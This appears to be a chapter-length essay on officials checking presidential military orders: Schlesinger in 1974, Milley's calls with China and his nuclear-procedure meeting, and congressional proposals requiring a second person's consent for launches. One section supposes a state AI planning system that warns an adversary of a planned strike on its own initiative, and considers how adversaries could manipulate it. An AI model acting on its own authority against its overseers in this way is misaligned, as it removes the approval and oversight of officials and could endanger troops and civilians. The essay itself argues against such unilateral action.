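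Seymour Hersh gave a fuller account in "The Pardon", an article in The Atlantic in August 1983. In April 1974 Joseph Laitin, a government press officer and a friend of Schlesinger's, telephoned Schlesinger. Laitin asked whether Nixon could authorise nuclear weapons without the secretary knowing, and whose orders would count if the Supreme Court told Nixon to leave and Nixon called in troops to surround Washington. Schlesinger said "Nice talking to you" and hung up. Hersh reported that Schlesinger called in Brown in late July. Laitin could vouch only for the phone call, not for that meeting. Hersh relied partly on an unnamed acquaintance for Schlesinger's reasons.

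History News Network quotes several officers who, when interviewed more than a decade later, scorned Schlesinger's message of August 9. General Bruce Palmer, who had headed Readiness Command, found it insulting to people in uniform. Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it "ridiculous". But they were talking about the written message, which nobody disputes. Moorer had also handed over to Brown on July 1, before the meeting Hersh described.

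Schlesinger gave his most careful version to Pentagon historians in November 1991. The OSD Historical Office quotes him recalling an instruction that officers should not act on any White House order that arrived "other than through me" and should pass it straight to him. In this account, he was concerned only with orders that bypassed him, and he said he had wanted to protect the integrity of the chain of command.

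### What Brown and Holloway remembered

According to History News Network, no public official ever supported Schlesinger's version. But Blaine Taylor, writing for the Warfare History Network, quotes two who did, at least in part. Brown thought the secretary had a responsibility to raise such matters. He said troop orders had to pass through a Pentagon command centre, so he would have heard of any such order within two minutes and been in Schlesinger's office thirty seconds later.

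Admiral James Holloway, who had just become chief of naval operations, remembered Brown arriving from Schlesinger's office with shaking hands and reading to the chiefs from notes. "We almost fell off our chairs," Holloway said. He is probably the best witness, because he had no obvious reason to make Schlesinger look good. But he heard the instruction second-hand, and he remembered it as a rule that no chief would carry out any order unless all of them agreed.

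The nuclear version reached many readers through Garrett Graff's 2017 Politico article about the nuclear "football". Graff wrote 43 years after the event and relied on Schlesinger's recollection. Coffee or Die, a magazine with a military readership, quotes Graff and repeats the claim that commanders were to check a launch order with Schlesinger or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. In their 2021 book *Peril*, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa used "pulling a Schlesinger" to describe what General Mark Milley needed to do about President Trump.

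| Account | What was to happen to an order from the White House |
|---|---|
| Press reports, August 1974 | The chiefs tell Schlesinger at once and do nothing without his say |
| Schlesinger, speaking in 1991 | If it bypassed him, it goes to him and nobody acts on it |
| Schlesinger, quoted by Taylor | Every order goes to him immediately |
| Holloway, quoted by Taylor | Nobody acts unless all the chiefs agree |
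| Graff, 2017 | Commanders check a nuclear launch order with Schlesinger or Kissinger |

*Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, the official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, states as fact in its concluding chapter that Schlesinger had a scheme to vet White House orders and potentially cancel them. The sources its opening chapter cites for the episode are Ford's memoir, the 1991 interview and Poole's study. They support a plan to hold orders back, but they don't show that Schlesinger thought he could cancel one.

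### Troops and missiles

The claim about troops is fairly well supported. Holloway remembered Brown talking about fears of "some sort of coup involving the military", and Schlesinger said the officer who worried him was General Robert Cushman, the commandant of the Marine Corps. Cushman had been Nixon's national security aide in the 1950s and later, as deputy director of the CIA, was involved in providing agency resources to Howard Hunt, one of the Watergate burglars. The nearest available troops were Marines under Cushman's command, at a barracks in Washington and at Quantico in Virginia. Schlesinger told an interviewer that he dreaded the "bloody mess" of having to bring in the Army to confront them.

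It is much less clear that Nixon ever considered using them. History News Network found no evidence, apart from Schlesinger's remarks, that he or his staff prepared any military resistance, and describes him by early August as a broken man who had accepted that he would resign. Taylor reports two slight pieces of evidence to the contrary. Schlesinger said Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, Holloway's predecessor, had told him that Nixon sounded out the chiefs the previous Christmas about whether the military would help keep him in power. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that on August 2 Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, told him that paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne Division might have to surround the White House for Nixon's protection. Kissinger called this nonsense, and Haig agreed. So somebody had at least raised the idea of using troops, although protecting a president from crowds is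 very different from staging a coup.

The evidence for the claim about missiles is weaker. Brown was explaining how troop orders travelled, Holloway remembered talk of a coup, and Schlesinger said he feared Marines at the White House. However, Laitin asked about nuclear weapons in April, and Schlesinger's 1991 phrase "any order" is broad enough to include a launch.

Kissinger's part in the story is the hardest to believe. He and Schlesinger were feuding bitterly, and in June 1974 Schlesinger told his subordinates to accept no guidance "under the sun" from the State Department on any subject. Schlesinger would have had to change his mind considerably by August to give Kissinger a say over nuclear launches. He may well have meant to question a strange launch order, as any secretary might, but it is unproven that he told nuclear commanders to wait for his approval.

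### What a secretary could lawfully do

Even if Schlesinger did all of this, missiles included, his reminder that orders had to come through the secretary of defense would only have restated the normal route. In 1974, as Taylor describes the system, orders went from the president through the secretary to the Joint Chiefs and then down the chain of command. Nixon had often ignored that route. Hersh reported that during Nixon's first term, the White House had sent combat orders for Vietnam straight to the Joint Chiefs, bypassing Melvin Laird, then the secretary. Schlesinger had watched this from the budget office, so he had good reason to expect that Nixon might try it again.

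The arrangement would have ensured that Schlesinger learned of an order and could delay it, but he had no legal authority to block one that he knew came from the president.

Nixon could also have ended the delay by dismissing Schlesinger. The deputy secretary, William Clements, got on far better with Nixon than with Schlesinger and was in place to take over. Taylor believes Nixon could have brought troops to Washington this way and the Joint Chiefs would have acquiesced, though the soldiers might have balked if ordered to fire. This is a guess, but Nixon had removed Archibald Cox in much the same way the previous October.

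The same check could have slowed a response to a real attack. On Brown's timings, an order would have taken two and a half minutes to reach Schlesinger if both men were at the Pentagon. That is a sixth of the fifteen minutes a submarine-launched missile might allow, and it leaves out any time for Schlesinger to ask questions. In practice he would probably have been on the president's emergency call already, and the check would have added very little delay. But if he was asleep or on a plane, a commander would have had to choose between waiting for him and ignoring his instruction. Schlesinger reportedly also feared that a hostile power would take advantage of the crisis in Washington, in which case he was adding a delay when he thought an attack was more likely.

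Secrecy made these problems worse, because Nixon could not overrule an arrangement he did not know about and Congress could not examine it. No one tested whether the people involved had understood it, either. If Holloway remembered correctly, the chiefs might have spent a crisis seeking one another's agreement while Schlesinger waited for an order to reach him.

### Was he right to do it?

Schlesinger's defenders can point out that the danger, if it existed, was immediate, while impeachment and a Senate trial would take months. A nuclear strike or a clash between Marines and the Army would have been impossible to undo, and asking for a pause was a mild step by comparison. They can add that Schlesinger had a legitimate role, since the Senate had confirmed him unanimously and he was already in the chain of command. If Nixon never gave a bad order, the arrangement would do no harm except in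 a real attack.

This defence works much better for troops than for missiles. No real emergency would have required Marines at the White House within minutes, so Schlesinger could safely have held such an order for an hour while he found out what was happening. He could have made the same argument about an unprovoked nuclear first strike, but a commander who received a launch order might not have known whether it was a first strike or retaliation. An instruction to check every launch order would have applied to both.

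The main objection is that Schlesinger was unelected, and Nixon had been re-elected by a landslide less than two years earlier. If a defense secretary may privately decide that a president is unfit and restrict his orders, a later secretary could do the same with less cause. The evidence about Nixon's state of mind was also thin. In the version Taylor takes from the biographer Anthony Summers, Laitin telephoned Schlesinger because Nixon had just run into him on a White House staircase, wild-eyed and pursued by Secret Service agents. The encounter was alarming, but it lasted only a few seconds and Laitin was not a doctor.

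Schlesinger's later record makes the objection stronger. In 1975, President Ford, whose sanity nobody was questioning, came to believe that Schlesinger had deliberately ignored his orders during the fall of Saigon and the crisis over the Mayaguez, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized. Ford may have been unfair, since the two men disliked each other. But Schlesinger was famously sure of his own judgement, and a secretary like that can easily mistake a policy he dislikes for a sign that the president is unfit.

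Holloway thought the chiefs needed no instruction. He said they had an average of forty years' experience and "would have found a way to make sure that the right thing happened". Perhaps they would have, but that would still have been the same kind of private check, run by five unelected officers instead of one civilian, with even less agreed in advance.

### Why nobody used the Twenty-fifth Amendment

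The Twenty-fifth Amendment, in force since 1967, offered a lawful way to deal with an unfit president. As a member of the Cabinet, Schlesinger would have had a vote on whether Nixon was able to do his job. Declaring Nixon unable would have passed command of the armed forces to Ford, and officers would no longer have had to decide which of Nixon's orders to delay.

Removing Nixon under the Twenty-fifth Amendment required the agreement of Vice President Ford, who was determined not to get involved. Haig told Ford on August 1 to be ready to take over, according to Woodward in *Writing an End to Watergate*. The next day Ford telephoned Haig and said he had "no intention of recommending what President Nixon should do" about resigning, as Ford later told Congress in testimony quoted in The New York Review of Books. Ford stood to become president, so any push from him would have looked like an attempt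 to take the office. He also disclosed six options that Nixon had considered before resigning. One was to step aside temporarily under the same amendment, but that would have required Nixon's consent.

The amendment was also a poor fit for the case against Nixon. It deals with a president who cannot do the job, while most of Nixon's accusers said that he had abused it, which is a matter for impeachment. A president who was drinking but still able to hold meetings and sign papers could have contested the declaration. Resignation was easier, and by early August Nixon was already moving towards it. He left office eight days after Haig's warning to Ford.

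Schlesinger apparently never raised his fears with Ford while Ford was vice president. Ford later accepted an assurance that there had been no special instructions, which he is unlikely to have done if Schlesinger had told him about them. Schlesinger's apparent silence is hard to excuse. Ford might have refused to act, but the Cabinet could do nothing without him. If Schlesinger had warned Ford in July, he could at least have delayed a doubtful order while Ford and the Cabinet decided whether Nixon should still be giving orders.

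## What did General Milley do in 2020 and 2021, and did he have the authority?

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the authority for most of what he did in the last months of Donald Trump's first term. A chairman may reassure a Chinese general with the defense secretary's knowledge, explain nuclear launch procedures to the Speaker of the House, and review them with his own staff. He may not promise to warn China of an American attack or make a nuclear launch depend on his agreement. Milley later admitted to a mild version of the promise. Accounts conflict on whether he tried to make launches depend on his agreement.

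The controversy began in September 2021 with *Peril*, in which Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described two "secret" calls to China and a tense meeting of officers at the Pentagon. Milley responded with two memoranda to Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders* and *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*. He also testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on September 28 (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). He was defending his job, so his account should be read with some caution, but it gives dates and names that others could check, and he offered the senators his emails, phone logs and witnesses. These are the civilian leaders who, by his account, knew about each event.

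| Event | Who knew beforehand | Whom Milley told afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Call to General Li, October 30, 2020 | Defense Secretary Mark Esper, who told him to make it | Esper's office, within 30 minutes |
| Call to General Li, January 8, 2021 | The staff of Acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller | Miller, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and White House chief of staff Mark Meadows |
| Call from Speaker Pelosi, January 8 | Nobody, since she called him | Miller |
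| Meeting on launch procedures, January 8 | Nobody mentioned | Nobody mentioned |

### The call of October 30, 2020

By the autumn of 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. Milley's memorandum lists other signs of this fear. In August, Chinese scholars worried that Trump would provoke a conflict to win the November election. In September, state media speculated about an "October Surprise", and on October 21 foreign media claimed that all five of China's regional commands were on high alert. Griffing reports in *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War* that the Pentagon later linked these rumours to a large Chinese military drill, extra deployments and higher readiness. Forces that expect a surprise attack are more likely to mistake a routine patrol for the start of one.

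On October 22, Esper held a video conference with Milley and the admiral in charge of American forces in the region, and told Milley to contact General Li Zuocheng, his counterpart in the People's Liberation Army. According to Talking Points Memo's *Esper Warned Armed Forces Against Being Coopted By Trump*, Esper wrote in his memoir that he had also sent China a reassuring message himself. A Chinese military spokesperson announced Esper's assurance on October 29, so the main message was already public when Milley spoke to Li the next day.

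Eight people sat in on the call, which used a dedicated video link between Washington and Beijing. The call was also part of a routine, as Milley and Li had agreed in 2019 to talk every quarter and the Pentagon's written guidance for 2020 called for regular contacts of this kind. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) treats them as ordinary crisis prevention. It counts three calls between the two men in 2020, while Milley's memorandum lists two.

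Milley therefore had a strong case that he had the authority to call Li. Richard Kohn, a historian at the University of North Carolina, told Greenberg and Jacobson that such calls are established practice. He knew of no written rules for them, only traditional ones such as protecting secrets and not violating the policy or orders of the president or secretary. The Pentagon's guidance on China makes Milley's case stronger than Kohn supposed. James Joyner of Marine Corps University thought that reassuring Li on the record, in a room full of officials, would be "not only acceptable but sound".

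President Trump, however, apparently did not know about the calls. Milley "never told me," he said, according to Huang and Chan's *US General Milley defends calls to Chinese counterpart during Trump presidency*. This is awkward because Milley told the senators that his duty was to convey the president's intent. But a chairman can normally rely on the secretary of defense to know what the president wants, and if anyone should have told Trump, it was Esper. Trump also said he had "never even thought" of attacking China, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021), so Milley had described his intentions correctly.

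### The promise to warn Li

Woodward and Costa reported that Milley went further on the October call and told Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Axios' *Pentagon confirms top general reassured China during last days of Trump* (2021) reported that Milley's spokesman confirmed the reassurance the day after the story broke. OPB's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict* (2021) noted that the spokesman did not directly address the promise to call. Milley also left the promise out of his memorandum and opening statement. On September 29, Singman (2021) reported for Fox News that Milley had confirmed telling Li he would likely call before any attack. Milley said he had held the conversation at Esper's direction. Esper had told him to reassure Li, which is different from approving an offer to warn him.

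Milley may have meant only that a war would not start suddenly. The two countries would probably go through weeks of tension first, and their generals would be talking throughout. The way the calls were arranged supports this reading. Milley wrote that he could reach the Chinese military only by requesting a call with Li through the American embassy in Beijing, and that these requests took days if not weeks to coordinate, so he could hardly have warned Li an hour before a strike.

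If Milley meant it literally, he was offering to reveal an American operation to the enemy and endanger the people carrying it out. No chairman has the authority to do that. Duke University's *America needs to know exactly what General Milley said* (2021), a post on the law school's Lawfire blog, found nothing surprising in calls between counterparts, even hostile ones, but called the reported wording "mindboggling". Senator Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, accused Milley of contemplating a "treasonous leak". Rubio's charge seems too strong, since there was no planned attack to leak, but he was right that a general cannot make such an offer.

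The promise was also a poor way to prevent a war, because it could help only while Washington had no plans to attack. In that case, if Li believed the promise, he could treat Milley's silence as a sign that China was safe. If Washington did decide to attack, Milley would have had to either break his word or warn Li, which would have given China a reason to strike first.

### The call of January 8, 2021

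The dates in Milley's memorandum show that his staff arranged the second call before Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, although early reports linked the call to the riot. Trump dismissed Esper on November 9. Milley's staff first tried to set up a call for November 18, but the two generals did not speak that month. On December 31 the Chinese side proposed January 8 or January 15, and two days before the riot the staffs settled on January 8. The Pentagon's China office helped review Milley's talking points on January 5. By the time of the call, Li must have wanted to hear about the riot.

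According to Woodward and Costa's book, Milley told Li that the United States was "100 percent steady" and that democracy could be "sloppy sometimes". Eleven people attended the call. OPB reported that Milley also spoke to military leaders from Britain, Russia and Pakistan after the riot, so China was not singled out. *Claims that top US general Mark Milley made 'secret' calls*, a Politico article republished by the South China Morning Post, reported that insiders thought the book's talk of secret calls was exaggerated.

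When the story broke, Miller told Fox News that he had not authorised the calls and that Milley should resign. Two days later he said he had been criticising the October call, made before he took office, and that he probably would not have been told about such routine contacts. Milley testified that the two staffs had coordinated the January call and that he had briefed Miller in person afterwards. Both men may be right, if Miller's staff knew in advance and Miller found out later. That is adequate for a routine call, but weaker support than Esper's direct instruction in October.

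It is less clear whether Milley believed what he was telling Li. Woodward and Costa wrote that by this time he was certain Trump was in serious mental decline. If they were right about his view, he was giving Li an assurance that he partly doubted and had no power to guarantee. It is also hard to tell whether the call helped. Milley's memorandum notes reports on January 30 that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness, but Joe Biden had become president ten days earlier, which explains the change at least as well.

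### Could an AI system contact an adversary?

On both calls, Milley reduced the danger of war by giving an adversary information. The calls were acceptable because the defense secretary had ordered them or his staff had coordinated them, other officials had checked the talking points, about ten people were listening, and Congress could question Milley afterwards. One might want state AI to give an adversary information too, for instance if it detects that another country is about to mistake an exercise for an attack. This raises no new problem if the system only transmits a message that officials have approved in the same way. A system that decided for itself to contact Beijing would be acting without that authorization or oversight.

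If the planning system from the earlier example received an order for a surprise air strike in twelve hours and warned the target country, that country might move its aircraft and civilians out of the way or attack first. The system could not predict which. It might also have misunderstood the order, which could be a bluff or rest on intelligence it lacks. An officer who leaks a plan faces the same uncertainties, but he usually knows more about the people involved and has to answer for the result.

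An AI system is also easier to manipulate than an officer. An adversary that knew the system would give warnings in a bad enough crisis could fake the signs of one to draw out American plans. If the adversary obtained a copy of the system, it could test thousands of deceptions until it found one that worked, which Li could not do with Milley. Governments would be foolish to deploy a system with this weakness, so state AI should have no authority to warn an adversary on its own initiative, even when many people would admire an officer for doing so. It could still tell its own government that the other side seems frightened. Esper ordered the October call in response to such signs.

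### What Milley told Pelosi

Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, telephoned Milley on January 8 to ask what would prevent an unstable president from launching nuclear weapons. Woodward and Costa printed what they described as a transcript, in which Milley seemed to agree with her that Trump was "crazy". Milley told the senators he had replied that he was "not qualified to determine the mental health of the President". His memorandum does not include this reply and records only that Pelosi made "various personal references characterizing the President". An accurate transcript would be better evidence than his memory, but Milley may have been going along with a frightened caller rather than giving his own view.

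By his own account, Milley told Pelosi that the president is the sole authority for launching nuclear weapons but "doesn't launch them alone", and repeatedly assured her that there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch. According to *Peril*, he said the military would not allow "anything crazy, illegal, immoral, or unethical to happen", a promise that no chairman of the Joint Chiefs has the power to keep.

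Even by his own account, Milley reassured Pelosi more than he should have. She was worried about Trump, not an accident or a rogue officer, and a launch that Trump ordered with the right codes would have been authorised. Of Milley's three assurances, only the one about illegal launches addressed her concern. It depended on officers refusing an order, and nobody at the 2017 hearing could show that such a refusal had ever worked. He gave her no assurance about an order that was legal but reckless. He could not go into detail on an unclassified line, but he could have used public facts to tell her that nobody could veto the president.

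Milley acted within his role when he took the call from a senior member of Congress. He described the procedure in general terms and immediately told Miller about the conversation.

Pelosi had no legal power to stop or delay a launch. She also could not check what Milley told her, because the documents that set out the procedures are classified. She could voice her alarm publicly, which she did the same day, and she could start an impeachment. The House impeached Trump on January 13. Although this was very quick for Congress, it was far too slow to stop a launch, and the Senate did not vote until February, after he had left office. Senator Dick Durbin later said that many Democrats had been "counting on" Milley to avoid a disaster. They were relying on a general with no command authority because they had no faster way to restrain the president themselves.

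### The meeting about launch procedures

After Pelosi's call, Milley gathered some of his staff, including the vice chairman, the heads of intelligence and operations, and the watch officer from the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon post that would handle a launch order. He described the meeting as a short refresher on procedures that the staff practise daily.

*Peril* gives a much more dramatic version, which two Republican critics, Senators Charles Grassley and Jim Banks, quoted in letters to the Pentagon's inspector general (Grassley and Banks, 2025). In the passages they quote, Milley feared Trump could "go rogue", wanted to "inject, if not require" a second opinion, and felt he needed to "pull a Schlesinger", after the defense secretary who reportedly told officers in 1974 to bring him any order from Nixon. Milley went round a room of officers, who "seemed nervous and bewildered",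 asking each of them "Got it?", and each answered "Yes sir". Grassley and Banks took this as an order not to act on the president's instructions without checking with Milley first.

If Milley only reminded the officers that he was part of the process, he was correct. Under the Unified Command Plan, which Trump had signed, messages between the president and the combatant commanders go through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". Milley also wrote that the process requires a decision conference, which he would join, where the group, including lawyers, discusses legality and proportionality. Most of the people in the room worked for him, and Pentagon directives made him responsible for running the command system, so he could instruct them on procedure without commanding any forces.

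But the president can set those rules aside. Suppose Trump had called the command center, proved his identity and said that he did not want Milley involved. An officer who had taken Milley's words as a reminder might have found this strange and alerted the secretary, but would then have passed the order on. An officer who thought he had sworn to check with Milley would have held the order until he reached Milley. If the officer also believed that Milley had to agree, Milley's words would have amounted to a concurrence requirement, a rule that an order has no effect until a second person consents. A chairman cannot create such a rule by talking to a few subordinates.

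Milley probably stayed on the right side of this line, though not by much. The officers' "Yes sir" could have been a response to a reminder as easily as to a new order, and he denied to Congress, in both his memorandum and his opening statement, that he had tried to change the process. But he wanted to require a second opinion and was plainly tempted to go further, and asking each officer for a personal answer goes beyond an ordinary refresher. His memorandum mentions telling Miller about Pelosi's call but doesn't mention telling him about the meeting. No launch order came, so nobody found out what the officers thought they had agreed to.

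### The argument over civilian control

Rubio urged Biden to dismiss Milley, saying his conduct threatened to "tear apart" the principle of civilian control. Grassley and Banks argued in more detail that the president is supposed to control the military, and that a general who acts because he cannot trust the president reverses that relationship. They also thought the comparison with Schlesinger counted against Milley, because Schlesinger was a civilian in the chain of command and Milley was a general outside it. Their objection is fair even if Milley's fears were justified, because a later chairman could use the same methods against a president whose policies he merely disliked.

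The senators also saw a contradiction. Milley had testified that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack China, but according to the book he took precautions against such an attack. This objection is weaker, because Milley could have been sure that no attack was planned and still have worried that a president he considered unstable would suddenly order one.

Milley's defenders replied that he had disobeyed no order and that his contacts with China were routine. Senator Jack Reed, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that de-escalating international tensions was part of Milley's job. The writer Max Boot thought Milley had no choice, but Milley could at least have taken his fears about Trump to Miller or the vice president. Woodward and Costa did report that he confided in Pompeo, who as a Cabinet member would have had a vote on declaring Trump unable to serve.

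Specialists in civil-military relations were more cautious than the politicians. Lindsay Cohn of the Naval War College told Greenberg and Jacobson that no rule limits what a chairman may discuss with commanders, and that whether this discussion was inappropriate "depends entirely on what was said". Joyner, who approved of reassuring Li, said it would have been "highly inappropriate" for Milley to tell Li he would refuse an order to attack. They spoke before Milley testified. His testimony largely settles the question of the reassurance to Li in his favour, but it counts against him on the offer to call ahead and leaves the staff meeting in dispute.

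### What happened to Milley afterwards

Biden said he had "great confidence" in Milley, who served out his term as chairman and retired in 2023. Grassley and Banks asked the Pentagon's inspector general in August 2022 to investigate him. The following May, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2023) replied that further inquiry was not warranted. Inspector General Robert Storch had examined four books, Milley's testimony and hundreds of pages of records, some of them classified. He did not explain his reasoning, so his letter is not a finding that everything Milley did was proper, but he reached his decision after seeing more of the evidence than Milley's critics had.

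Trump suggested during his next campaign that Milley deserved execution for his conduct. Biden pardoned Milley in January 2025 to protect him from prosecution by the incoming administration. Milley said he did not want to spend his remaining years fighting people who might seek "retribution for perceived slights", according to Military Times' *Senators demand new investigation into former Gen. Milley's conduct* (2025).

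The pardon did not stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from withdrawing Milley's security detail and suspending his security clearance on January 28, as CBS News reported. Hegseth also ordered a new inquiry into whether to reopen the decision on Milley's retirement rank, so Milley could lose a star. Hegseth later threatened Senator Mark Kelly with a similar review.

Trump had dismissed Storch days earlier, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's acting inspector general reviewing order of Mark Milley investigation*. Storch's acting successor, Steven Stebbins, took over the inquiry, which was still under way in May 2025, when Grassley and Banks asked him to answer their earlier questions as well.

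## Would requiring a second person's consent solve the problem?

Milley could not make a nuclear launch depend on his agreement, but Congress might be able to require a second person's consent. This concurrence requirement would make a rash first strike much harder to order, and it need not slow the response to an attack. How well it worked would depend mainly on whose consent the president needed. Cabinet officers are quick to reach, but the president can dismiss them. The president cannot dismiss members of Congress, but they take longer to consult and know less about the crisis.

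Suppose no attack is under way, but at 9 p.m. the president picks a prepared strike on a hostile country's missile bases and wants it launched by 10. Under the present rules, officers at the Pentagon check the president's identity and send the order to the crews. Each of the main proposals would change what happens in that hour.

### A declaration of war

The strictest proposal is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues introduced in January 2025. The House has a matching bill, H.R. 669. Both would bar the government from spending money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike in the declaration.

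The president would therefore need a vote of both houses. Congress can act quickly, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, but it can't act within an hour. An open debate would also warn the target, so in practice the bill would rule out a surprise first strike.

A ban on spending would not physically stop a launch, because the government has already bought the weapons and pays the crews anyway. Officers would still have to enforce the ban by refusing the order, but the bill would make refusing much easier. The head of Strategic Command would only have to judge whether Congress had authorised the strike, not whether it was proportionate. The president could still dismiss him and try his deputy, but the deputy would face the same clear prohibition.

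In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons expert at Princeton, called the bill a good step. But he said it would not help if Congress had worded its authorisation broadly at the start of a war and the president decided late in that war, perhaps years later, to use nuclear weapons for bad reasons.

The definition of first use also needs work. The 2017 version, examined in Mulligan's legal memorandum for Congress, *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (2017), let the president decide whether an enemy had launched a nuclear strike. Under the 2025 text, a U.S. nuclear strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has taken place against the United States, its territories or its allies. This makes it harder for a president to invent an attack.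 But the bill names no substitute for either official, so if the attack killed one of them, retaliation might legally count as first use. The wording also probably doesn't cover missiles still in the air. Congress could fix both problems with a sentence or two.

### Certificates from the cabinet

Five days after the 2017 Senate hearing, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed a lighter check. Before a first strike, the secretary of defense would certify that the order was valid, meaning it definitely came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could designate someone else to do this. The requirement would not apply if an enemy was attacking.

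The two Columbia University professors wanted to prevent a president from starting a nuclear war without talking to anyone, with the military going along. They also wanted to keep officers from refusing without clear legal backing, which would damage civilian control even if the officers were right about the strike. A third concern was a false order from a hacker or an unhinged aide. With certificates, a commander could cite a missing signature as grounds for refusing, instead of his own opinion of the president.

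In the nine o'clock case, the two certificates might take only minutes, although a conscientious attorney general would want longer. Designees would act for officials who were asleep or on a plane. But the president could dismiss both officials or, with time to plan, install compliant ones beforehand.

The certificates also wouldn't stop a reckless order that was lawful. Both officials should sign any order that came from the president and broke no law, however foolish they thought it. The attorney general may also interpret the law generously. Mulligan cites a 2001 Justice Department memorandum which concluded that the president alone could decide the amount, method and timing of force against terrorists. Blair described a stricter version in which the attorney general would certify that the strike was proportionate and that no alternative would be enough. This would require some judgement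 about whether the strike was necessary.

Representative Scott Peters has introduced a simpler version in the House. The *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* would require only the secretary of defense to certify that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The certificate would go to five leaders of Congress no more than seven days before the strike. They would have no vote, and the bill sets no minimum notice, so they might not receive the certificate until the moment of launch. The bill makes exceptions for a declared war, a response to a nuclear attack, and a launch after warning systems have detected incoming missiles.

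*Rep. Peters Introduces Bill to Limit the President's Authority* (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2025) lists among the bill's supporters William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who once ran the National Security Agency. The bill would at least require one named person to take responsibility in writing. But that person works for the president, and the bill leaves out even the second cabinet officer whom Betts and Waxman wanted.

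### The vice president and the Speaker

A president cannot dismiss the vice president or the Speaker of the House. For this reason, *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018) proposes that a launch require the agreement of the next two people in the line of presidential succession, who normally hold those offices. The president would still choose the plan, which either of the others could veto but not rewrite.

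The Federal Emergency Management Agency tracks everyone in the line of succession at all times, so that the Pentagon can find the next president if the current one dies. Gronlund and colleagues would use the same system to put the vice president and the Speaker on a secure line. They argue that if the government trusts this system to hand over launch authority in an emergency, it should also trust it to connect two more people to a call.

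The vice president and the Speaker would ask whether the strike was lawful and whether the order was valid. Unlike Betts and Waxman, Gronlund and colleagues call an order valid only if the president was mentally fit to give it. The duty officer who checks the codes cannot judge that, and using the Twenty-fifth Amendment to declare a president unable to serve would take too long.

Their rule would cover retaliation as well as first use. If the Pentagon could not reach two others during a massive surprise attack, or when missiles were minutes away, the president could act with one of them or alone. Neither exception applies to the nine o'clock order. If the Speaker was on a plane without a secure connection, the Pentagon would turn to the president pro tempore of the Senate, who is next in line. The cabinet secretaries come after that, and the president can dismiss them, so the check gets weaker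 as the Pentagon moves down the list.

An official whom the president cannot fire may still depend on the president in other ways. A vice president owes the job to the president and usually hopes for the party's support later. As vice president, Gerald Ford would not discuss whether Nixon should resign. A Speaker from the president's party might be just as deferential, and neither would know the targets as well as a general. Still, both would be much harder to pressure than a defense secretary whom the president could replace the same day.

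### A committee of Congress

Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, wanted a larger group to decide. In the Federation's *Common Ground* (1984), he worried mainly that a president who was losing a conventional war in Europe would use nuclear weapons first. Stone argued that this would start a new and far more dangerous war, and that the Constitution leaves such decisions to Congress. Since the full Congress is slow and public, he proposed a committee of a dozen or so senior members that could meet quickly and in secret. It could approve or refuse a first strike but not propose one.

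A bill that the Federation drafted in 1975 gave the committee fourteen members: the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each of five congressional committees. The president would need a majority, or eight votes. Each party would normally hold seven seats, so the president would need at least one vote from the opposition.

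Finding and briefing enough members for the nine o'clock strike would probably take hours. If fewer than eight could be reached, there would be no majority and no strike. The president could not dismiss any of them.

Under Stone's proposal, the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on receiving the order, would ask the secretary of state whether the committee had approved it. This gives the president some control over the answer, because a president could replace a secretary of state who said no. It would be safer for the committee to tell the Pentagon its decision directly.

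### Speed against independence

The times in this table are rough estimates for the nine o'clock order.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Time needed | Can the president dismiss them? | If they cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war | Both houses of Congress | A day or more | No | No strike |
| Two cabinet certificates | Secretary of defense and attorney general | Minutes to hours | Yes | Their designees decide |
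| One cabinet certificate | Secretary of defense | Minutes to hours | Yes | No strike, since the bill names no substitute |
| Line of succession | Vice president and Speaker | Minutes | No | The next in line decides |
| Congressional committee | Eight of fourteen senior members | Probably hours | No | No strike without eight votes |

The earlier calculation about replacing officials shows roughly how much dismissal matters. Suppose each person independently refuses a bad order half the time. The order gets past the vice president and the Speaker 25% of the time. The odds are the same with two cabinet officers if the president accepts their first answer. If the president can replace each of them up to three times, the order gets through about 88% of the time.

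Stone's committee would approve the same order about 40% of the time. That is worse than requiring consent from both the vice president and the Speaker, because either of them can veto the order, while a single committee member can be outvoted. The committee does better, though, if each person refuses nine bad orders in ten. One in a hundred would then get past the vice president and the Speaker, and fewer than one in 50,000 would get past the committee. The committee would never do that well in practice, because politicians hear the same briefing and follow their parties, so they don't decide independently. But requiring an opposition vote would help even if everyone voted on party lines.

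Only the full Congress and Stone's committee could openly refuse a strike on the grounds that it was a bad idea. The other proposals let the second person judge only whether the order is lawful, where it came from, or the president's state of mind. A Speaker who thought a lawful strike would be a disaster might call it unlawful in order to stop it. That might save many lives, but it would be more honest to let the Speaker judge whether the strike is wise.

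### Can Congress limit the commander in chief?

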